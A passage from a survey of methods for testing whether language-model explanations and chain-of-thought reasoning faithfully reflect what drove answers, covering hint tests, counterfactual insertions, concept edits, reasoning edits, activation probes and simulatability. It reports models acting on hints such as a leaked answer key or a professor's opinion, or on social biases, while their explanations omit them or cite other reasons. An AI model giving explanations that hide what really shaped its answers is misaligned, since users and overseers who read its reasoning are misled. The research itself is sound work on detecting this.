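| Metadata gives the option as the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects the option | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| A leaked answer key gives the option | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All five | 82.6 | 69.7 |

For the professor hint, the first method accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the opposite happened only twice. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason. A model might note the opinion, say it will solve the problem itself, and then give the professor's answer. The choice of method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the first method, with 98.9 percent, and seventh under the second, with 68.3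 percent. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the results show that the two measure different things but not which is more accurate.

For a reasoning model, the experimenter also has to decide which text counts as the explanation. *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both used keyword searches to compare the reasoning before the answer with the final response. In 55.4 percent of the second study's 10,506 influenced cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its response, and in only 0.5 percent did it mention the hint in its response but not in its reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its responses. This model would therefore seem fairly open about hints to a developer who reads its reasoning, but not to a user who sees only its responses.

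An explanation that omits the inserted word isn't always false. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the word might shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then determines the prediction. An explanation that cited that part would be accurate but incomplete. They think such cases are rare when words are added rather than deleted, and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway, because adding the word changed the prediction. But they did not test how rare these cases are.

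*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The hint might lead the model to write down different arguments, which then determine the answer. The reasoning would correctly show what the answer depended on but leave out where the arguments came from. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the reasoning played no part in the answer. But the omission would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the professor's opinion had swayed the model.

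The test can also miss causes. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the prediction, adding a second one will hardly change the probabilities, even if the model relies on both. Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation mentioning the second reason would then score lower, because the added word appears irrelevant.

### From words to concepts

Explanations usually refer to ideas such as a person's age or experience, which may be spread over several words. Matton and colleagues therefore change whole concepts. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

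In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with each one changed or removed. The tested model answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the answers to the edited and original questions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect of one edit = Σ *Q*(answer) · ln[*Q*(answer) / *P*(answer)]

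where *P* is the distribution of answers to the original question and *Q* the distribution after the edit. Applied directly to the percentages in the nursing example, this gives

0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

If gender had made no difference, the result would have been 0. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason, counting explanations for both the original and edited questions. For gender, it was 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal and explanation-implied effects across the concepts in a question.

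Matton and colleagues tested 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both, but the uncertainty is too large for a firm ranking. On the social questions, for example, the 90 percent interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

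The individual concepts are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking an oven temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which is incompetent. The men's wealth had a large causal effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64), but GPT-4o never gave it as a reason. It always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03). GPT-4o's score on this question was −0.34. A plain correlation over the question's three concepts would be about −0.5, but three points are too few for a reliable estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that also draws on the other questions.

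GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although wealth also affected its answers (0.28) and its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth as a reason (0.02). The score was high because the men's tasks had an even larger effect and the explanations always mentioned them. The correlation can therefore be high even when the explanations omit the influence that a reader would most want to know about.

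All three models almost always answered that the question could not be decided, and the two GPT models explained that the described behaviour was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, though his behaviour was just as ambiguous as before. The researchers conclude that mentioning a social group had contributed to the models' refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, and that the explanations hid this.

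In a medical example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment for a patient who had collapsed. The patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on the model's choice (0.32), but the model never gave it as a reason in its explanations. It cited her vital signs every time, though their effect was only 0.07. Few readers would notice anything wrong, since doctors normally mention vital signs.

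These results depend on the second language model, which has to identify the concepts, edit them cleanly and decide whether an explanation treats them as reasons. Matton and colleagues found that this model sometimes made mistakes. Their method also assumes that one concept can change without affecting another, an assumption that fails when concepts are correlated. But concept edits have an advantage over random adverbs because they test the kinds of reasons explanations give.

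### Improving the scores

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, improved scores on this test without training the model. The model first answers and explains, then receives a list of the five input words that mattered most for its answer and revises the explanation. They tried four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. On average, the initial explanations left out 54.81 percent of the inserted words that changed the prediction. After three rounds of revision, the explanations left out 36.02 percent when the list came from the model's attention weights and 37.23 percent when the model wrote the list itself.

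The explanations also became longer, and a longer explanation is more likely to include the inserted word. Length can't account for the whole improvement, because general written criticism produced even longer explanations but lowered the rate only to 47.58 percent. However, Wang and Atanasova used only the original counterfactual test, which doesn't penalize irrelevant mentions. Giving a model five input words and asking it to revise its explanation is likely to make it mention more words, whether or not they are relevant. Without the mention rate for inserted words that didn't affect the prediction, we can't tell how much more informative the explanations became.

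*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the model 1 point for each explanation that meets the paper's definition of faithfulness. This discourages the model from mentioning irrelevant insertions as well as from omitting relevant ones. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the prediction, so a model that always or never mentioned them would score 0.5 on average. The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with two kinds of insertion, random words and hints such as a teacher's opinion.

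Before applying this reward, the researchers tested whether the models could learn to recognise influential insertions by training them to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their prediction. On random words, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Yet when the same models had to explain their predictions, they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote something generic.

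Reinforcement learning with the new reward changed the explanations. On random words, phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, and the gains carried over to ComVE and StrategyQA, two datasets not used in training. For hints, the paper reports scores of 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so at least one pair may be a mistake. The explanations did not copy more of the input than before, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, which may make them less useful to readers who want the full reasoning.

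The training also used fixed labels for which insertions were influential, based on the original model's predictions. Training could change the model's predictions, so an insertion that once changed the prediction might no longer do so. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from predictions moving towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. They did not measure how far the predictions had moved.

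Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was much weaker. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that Llama had learned a general rule about disclosing influences, since mentioning a random adverb has little in common with mentioning a teacher's opinion. But training on hints did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

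Doi and colleagues found more consistent transfer between formats. They trained models either to name the most important word, to redact it, or to replace it so that the prediction would change, and training on one format also improved performance on the others. But all three formats depend on finding the same influential word, so a model that had learned to find it could succeed at each. Moving from adverbs to hints requires the model to recognise a new kind of influence, and users would need it to do the same for biases that nobody had thought to include in the training.

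## When the explanation is altered, does the prediction follow?

The counterfactual test changes the input and then checks the explanation. In other tests, the experimenter gives a model the explanation without the input, builds a new input from the explanation, or edits the explanation before the model answers, and then checks the prediction.

### Explanations without the input

The free-text equivalent of the sufficiency test compares a model that predicts labels from explanations alone with one that also receives the input. If the explanations are sufficient, adding the input should improve accuracy only slightly. Wiegreffe and colleagues made this comparison with human-written explanations on all three of their datasets, including CoS-E v1.0, the source of the hamburger question. On CoS-E, the explanation-only model also received the answer options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

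| What the model receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Input and explanation | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Gain from the input, in points | 1.05 | 5.58 | 12.21 |

The CoS-E explanations are not sufficient by this measure, but that is hardly a fault, because people write explanations for readers who already have the question and so have no reason to repeat it. It is more reasonable to expect sufficiency when a passage of the input contains the answer, because people can often label such an input from the passage alone. The gap on e-SNLI is probably small because its creators told annotators to write self-contained explanations. Even so, an e-SNLI explanation can be ambiguous without its input. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is not a person", which could go with either contradiction or entailment.

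A high score wouldn't reveal much about the model that wrote the explanation either, because a model that has already produced its label can write an explanation that points to that label, whatever the label was based on. On CoS-E v1.0, the explanation-only model answered correctly 62.00 percent of the time when given explanations that the self-explaining model wrote after its label. That was about 8.5 percentage points higher than with explanations from a model that had never been given labels.

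### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The input reconstruction test of Atanasova and colleagues returns the stated reasons to the model that gave them. If *r* is a new input built from the explanation for input *x*, the explanation fails when

f(*r*) ≠ f(*x*)

Building *r* requires rules written for each dataset. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X can become the new premise and Y the new hypothesis, provided each is a sentence with a subject and a verb. In one example, the premise described people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going into work. The model predicted neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." This made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. For the new pair,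 the model predicted entailment, with the explanation that one was "a rephrasing" of the other.

In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. The test then replaces the sentence the model accepted with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the second and explained that monkeys have short necks. When "Monkeys have short necks" replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked its own explanation as the nonsensical sentence.

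Across four model designs, 22.7 to 40.3 percent of ComVE explanations failed. On e-SNLI, explanations failed for 7.7 to 9.7 percent of all test pairs, but the templates produced new inputs for only 39 to 45 percent of the pairs. Among the pairs that could be tested, 17 to 24 percent failed. Atanasova and colleagues found no workable rules for CoS-E.

A failure shows that the model's own reasons don't lead it to the same prediction, but those reasons may still have been correct the first time. In three of the four ComVE failures printed in the paper, the explanation contains "not", as in "Chocolate milk is not addictive". A model that tends to pick negated sentences as nonsensical will fail this test even when its explanation was right about the original pair.

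An unfaithful explanation can also pass this test. A model that labels e-SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone may give the new pair the same label, because Y often reuses the words of the original hypothesis.

### Edits to the reasoning before the answer

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, an experimenter can change the reasoning and let the model answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers edited it in four ways to look for different kinds of unfaithfulness.

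| Edit to the reasoning | Result that counts against it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short after each sentence | The answer stays the same | The answer was already fixed, so the missing sentences had no effect on it |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model is probably ignoring the text |
| Reword it | Accuracy falls | The phrasing carried information that readers would not see |
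| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy rises above its level without reasoning | The model gained from extra computation that the text does not describe |

For the second edit, another language model introduced an error into one sentence of the reasoning. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four TVs, if 30 percent own a TV and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2 percent. When "24%" was changed to "20%" in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead. This is evidence that the answer depended on the reasoning, since the error in the reasoning changed the answer.

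Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests by the area over a curve. The curve plots the share of unchanged answers against how much of the reasoning comes before the cut or the mistake. An area near 0 means that the edits almost never mattered. These are the results for four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Area, cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
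|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60 percent of answers on AQuA and fewer than 10 percent on ARC Easy. The LogiQA results show that reasoning can affect answers without improving them much.

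In the rewording test, a language model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest. The researchers did not have the ending paraphrased because it usually states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against hidden information in the phrasing. Dots did not improve accuracy, even when there were as many dots as tokens in the longest piece of reasoning.

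*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses dots differently, replacing the whole reasoning with a single "..." and counting each unchanged answer as unfaithful. A model that answers every question correctly with or without reasoning would pass the original test, because dots could not raise its accuracy, but it would fail the newer one on every question. Two studies that report a "filler" test may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

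Lanham and colleagues argue only that there are fewer ways for reasoning to be unfaithful when the answer depends on it. They do not treat an unchanged answer as proof of unfaithfulness.

### Easy questions and default answers

A model that could answer without its reasoning will usually keep its answer when someone damages the reasoning. Scores on these tests therefore depend on how hard the task is for the model. In the table above, the areas shrink as accuracy without reasoning rises. Lanham and colleagues saw the same pattern on addition problems, where reasoning changed fewer answers when the sums were easier or the model was larger. On six of the eight multiple-choice tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than smaller or larger models did. The researchers suggested that a less capable model might be better where faithful reasoning matters.

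An unchanged answer is evidence that the answer didn't need the text. But a difference in scores between models or tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning describes one model more accurately than another, or the same model more accurately on one task than another. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined the measure used in the comparison of model sizes, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, with a high share counted as unfaithful.

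Part of the problem is arithmetic. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions without reasoning and *b* with it, then both answers are right, and therefore the same, on at least

*a* + *b* − 1

of the questions. Llama 2 70B scored 92.35 percent on ARC Easy without reasoning and 91.80 percent with it. At least 84 percent of its answers had to match, however it used its reasoning. The actual figure was 91.89 percent, almost the same as its accuracy.

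Weak models can get the same score for another reason. On the harder ARC Challenge questions, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters was right about 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing among four options. Yet 99.8 percent of its answers stayed the same when it reasoned first, because it nearly always picked the same letter. When Bentham and colleagues listed the options in a different order for the prompts with and without reasoning, only 23.0 percent of its answers matched.

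To correct for such defaults, they divided the measure by a second share:

normalised score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling the options

The score divides the share of answers a model keeps when it reasons by the share of letters it keeps, without reasoning, when the options are shuffled. Suppose a weak model keeps 99 percent of its answers and 98 percent of its letters. Its score is 0.99 / 0.98, or 1.01, so reasoning changes its choices about as rarely as shuffling does. A strong model might keep 92 percent of its answers but only 30 percent of its letters, because it follows the right answer to its new position. Its score is 0.92 / 0.30, or 3.07, so the division makes it look much less faithful than the weak model.

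Across three model families and eight tasks, accuracy explained 2.5 percent of the variation in the original measure and 74 percent in the normalised one. With differently ordered options and no division, it explained 86.2 percent. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is a doubtful test of faithfulness. Some of this correlation is built into the normalised measure, since accurate models change letters more often when the options move, which lowers the divisor. That strengthens their case, because once default answers are corrected for, the measure adds little information beyond accuracy.

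Within a single model, the confound can even make a test rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined a score computed by removing one reasoning step at a time and averaging the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. They compared the score with human judgments of 633 pieces of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A faithful piece scored higher than an unfaithful one only 34.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Correct answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score of all (0.230), while correct answers that the annotators thought the model had justified after the fact averaged 0.405. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step.

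The human judgments are also imperfect, because annotators can't see how a model reached its answer. In the full set of 1,303 labelled pieces of reasoning, 69 percent of those marked unfaithful came with wrong answers, so annotators may have marked some unfaithful because the reasoning was bad. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful agreed with the judgments better (69.6 percent on the same scale) than any of the perturbation scores. However, the step-removal score also tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful in cases where a planted hint had changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, and those labels came from the experiment rather than from annotators.

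### Requiring a consistent argument

Counting changed answers also ignores what the model writes after an edit. A model might follow a planted mistake to a wrong conclusion and then give the right answer anyway. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) therefore requires both consistency and causal influence. An output is consistent if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer take the same position, or if the model openly justifies a change. The planted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the position of the model's later reasoning or its answer.

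Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, from mathematics and code to law and reviews of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote subtly flawed reasoning towards a particular wrong answer. The experimenters placed it at the start of the tested model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They scored only cases in which the flawed reasoning opposed the position that the model had taken without it. If χ is 1 for a consistent output and κ is 1 for causal influence, then

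faithful = 1 if χ(original output) = χ(altered output) = κ = 1, and 0 otherwise

Take the question about TVs again, and suppose the planted reasoning treats 24 percent as a share of the whole population. A model that originally gave a consistent argument for 7.2 percent might respond in three ways:

| Reasoning after the planted text | Final answer | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
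| Continues to 24 percent | 24 percent | Yes | Yes | Faithful, though wrong |
| Continues to 24 percent | 7.2 percent | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out the error and returns to 7.2 percent | 7.2 percent | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

Han and colleagues call cases like the second *silent corrections*. An older test would have shown only that the answer stayed the same. The third verdict seems harsh, because the text shows why the answer did not change. That verdict also brings back some of the difficulty confound, since a capable model is more likely to find the error.

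Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found 49.7 percent of the scored cases unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.06 percent for Magistral Small to 73.29 percent for Qwen3 32B. Model size did not reliably predict faithfulness. Qwen3 32B did far better than the 8B version (41.95 percent), but gpt-oss-120b (27.50 percent) did worse than gpt-oss-20b (32.11 percent). Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted text, with a lack of causal influence as a secondary cause, so the third verdict can't account for most of them.

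Faithfulness scores were lowest for code (24.18 percent) and mathematics (28.06 percent) and highest for legal questions (70.17 percent). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error in a proof or program before it can finish, which encourages it to correct the error without saying so, while a legal argument can proceed from many starting points. After they controlled for model and task, faithfulness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09), so the score is not just another measure of accuracy.

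Training also seemed to affect the score. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower when training on written examples was followed by reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers in the right format. The score fell from 60.05 to 46.32 percent for MiMo and from 61.38 to 50.93 percent for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because a version of MiMo that had only that stage scored 58.74 percent, about the same as the base model (59.33 percent).

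### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If an answer survives edits because the model had it from the start, there should be signs of it inside the model before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for these signs in five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism.

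The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Over 500 training questions, they took the average activations before a final "yes" and subtracted the average before a final "no":

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction *w*. The AUC in the table is the chance that this score ranks a question with a final "yes" above one with a final "no". The last two columns give the share of 50 initially correct answers that changed after an edit. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

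| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning | Changed by "..." (%) | Changed by incorrect reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 / 87.8 | 0.999 | 2 | 70 |
| Social judgments | 89.8 / 88.6 | 0.996 | 0 | 18 |
| Sports | 77.8 / 89.0 | 0.956 | 52 | 54 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 / 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 | 38 |

Across the five models, the AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks. It was lowest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning generally helped most. We would expect this if the models worked out more of those answers while reasoning.

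The two edits can give opposite results for the same model. On anachronisms, Gemma 2 9B almost never needed its reasoning to reach its answer, but it usually changed that answer when given incorrect reasoning. A changed answer after a planted mistake may therefore only show that incorrect reasoning can override an answer the model already had. It doesn't show that the original answer depended on the original reasoning.

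Cox and colleagues next tested whether *w* has a causal role. While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they added a multiple of *w* to its activations, pushing it towards the opposite answer. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to *w*. In one case, the altered model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest," so its reasoning can't have produced that answer.

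This is good evidence that information about the answer exists early and can affect the outcome, but weaker evidence that the model has already committed to an answer. Cox and colleagues kept adding *w* while the model wrote the answer itself, so some reversals may have come from a direct push on the final words. The sports result also calls for caution, because 52 percent of answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning, even though the activations predicted the final answer very well. Without the reasoning text, the model often did not use whatever *w* had picked up.

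The method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and adding *w* reversed barely more answers than adding random directions did. The paper suggests that models trained to reason at length depend more on what they write, but results from one model can't establish this.

### Explanations that come after the prediction

In predict-then-explain output, the model gives the label before the explanation, so editing the explanation cannot change the label. An experimenter can put the edited explanation into a new prompt and ask for another prediction, but this tests a different situation, in which the model reads the explanation before predicting. If the new prediction follows the edit, this shows that explanations can influence the model, including ones it would never have written. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When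 Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt often raised accuracy on classification tasks, and that explanations written by a different model were often among the most helpful. Those explanations could not have described how the tested model reached its earlier predictions.

Input reconstruction is more useful here because it doesn't assume that the explanation caused anything. It checks whether the model predicts the same label when given the stated reasons as input, so it provides evidence about explanatory faithfulness rather than causal faithfulness. Two of the four designs that Atanasova and colleagues tested generated the explanation conditioned on a label, and the test found contradictions in those as well.

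The same distinction applies to reasoning written before the answer if the model had already settled on that answer. In one of Cox and colleagues' questions, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. A model might detect the anachronism while reading the question and then write that iPhones did not exist in 1945. Cutting that sentence would leave the answer unchanged, so under the edit tests the reasoning would count as unfaithful, even though it gives the real reason for the answer. Changing "iPhone" to "radio" in the question would better test whether the anachronism is the model's real reason.

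## Does the explanation foretell predictions on changed inputs?

If a model calls the story of the soldier at Iwo Jima anachronistic and cites the iPhone, a reader can guess how it would answer if the soldier had a radio. Tests of simulatability measure how much such guesses improve. An observer, either a person or another model, predicts the tested model's output with and without the explanation:

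simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The observer has to match the model's output, even when that output is wrong, whereas the noise test of Wiegreffe and colleagues uses the correct answer as the target.

### Explanations that give the answer away

The simplest version uses the same input that the model has just explained. An example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem. The question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which lets an observer work out the model's answer whatever the real reason for it was. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. It inflates the gain, but they don't regard it as a fault, since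 by their estimate human-written explanations leak about 85 percent of the time on CoS-E and 97 percent on e-SNLI.

To correct for it, they trained a T5 model as the observer and had it predict from the input, the explanation or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can identify the output from the explanation alone. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two equal weight:

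LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Accuracy from input alone | Accuracy from input and explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 80% | 98% | 18 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| All | 1,000 | 79% | 94.2% | 15.2 |

The plain gain is 15.2 points, but the adjusted score is 4, the average of 18 and −10, because the explanations that don't state the answer mislead the observer.

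On CoS-E, the leakage adjustment reversed the ranking of model and human explanations. The observer was right 92.31 percent of the time with a predict-then-explain model's explanations, compared with 90.11 percent for human explanations of human answers. The adjusted scores were −1.31 for the model and 14.73 for people. Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations, and leakage predicted the ratings better than any other measure they tried, so people seem to like explanations that restate the answer.

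The correction is partial because, within the leaking group, an explanation that merely repeats the answer still produces a gain whenever the observer could not have guessed the answer from the input. Also, if 97 percent of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3 percent. The best model's score on e-SNLI was 6.74, with a margin of error of 4.53.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

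Changing the input makes it harder for an explanation to succeed by restating the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that BLT sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because they contain bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no, although its explanation implied yes.

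Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation, and people inferred the model's answers where the explanation allowed it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, the inferred answers matched the model's in 77 to 84 percent of cases. These rates had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). They did not measure how well people would have done without the explanations. The models got about 76 percent of the original questions right, so someone who knew the correct answers and ignored the explanations might have come close to the average match rate of 80 percent.

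*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes this baseline. The study tests 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets about health, business and ethics. In a typical task, the model predicts from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. For most datasets, the changed input was another profile from the same data that differed in one or two features, such as age or blood pressure. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of inputs.

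Five smaller or cheaper models served as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted the new answer first without the explanation and then with it. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, the study divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

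For Gemma 3 27B, this is (0.8114 − 0.7101) / (1 − 0.7101), or 0.349, so the explanations eliminated about a third of the observers' errors. The table gives percentages averaged over the five observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
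| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 points before normalisation. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

The last column gives the share of explanations that the paper calls highly misleading, roughly 5 to 15 percent. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Both choices spare the women, which the stated principle does not explain. The label is a little strong for the whole category, though, because the definition doesn't require that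 any observer would have been right without the explanation.

The normalised gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset but 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers' predictions much worse (−30.4 percent). Some errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 percent, compared with the actual 35.6 percent.

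### Useful or faithful?

An explanation might help an observer predict the model's answers on changed inputs without describing how the model reached its original answer. It could remind the observer that glucose matters in diabetes, and the observer could then make the prediction from general medical knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests for this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family wrote for the same answer.

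| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation (%) | Normalised gain, another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The paper emphasises that a model's own explanations always did better than other models' explanations, and takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Those explanations may well have been accurate, since capable models probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, though their accuracy can't have come from any connection to the tested model's reasoning. So only the difference between the two columns is evidence that an explanation is tied to a prediction. If observers are right about 72 percent of the time without an explanation,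 even the largest difference amounts to only about 1.2 extra correct predictions in a hundred.

Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changed answers when they had no explanation. When the tested model had kept its answer, Qwen 3 32B as observer wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem better supported, whether or not it described what the answer was actually based on.

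Observers may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on new inputs. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. In one comparison, a method that described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "board-certified" scored 0.712, the same as one that described it with "Scholarship" and "Professor".

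Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stopped observers from answering directly, but it brought back leakage, and the best-scoring "explanation" simply named the hidden class. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and testing more often on the classifier's errors, where general knowledge helps less.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that an observer would find surprising. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An explanation that blamed the parameter names would help an observer predict this change, whereas knowing how the function works would not. The researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activations,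 and none helped an observer predict the effects of such edits better than the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. The researchers checked one tool's outputs for statements that the feature caused the behaviour, and found them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

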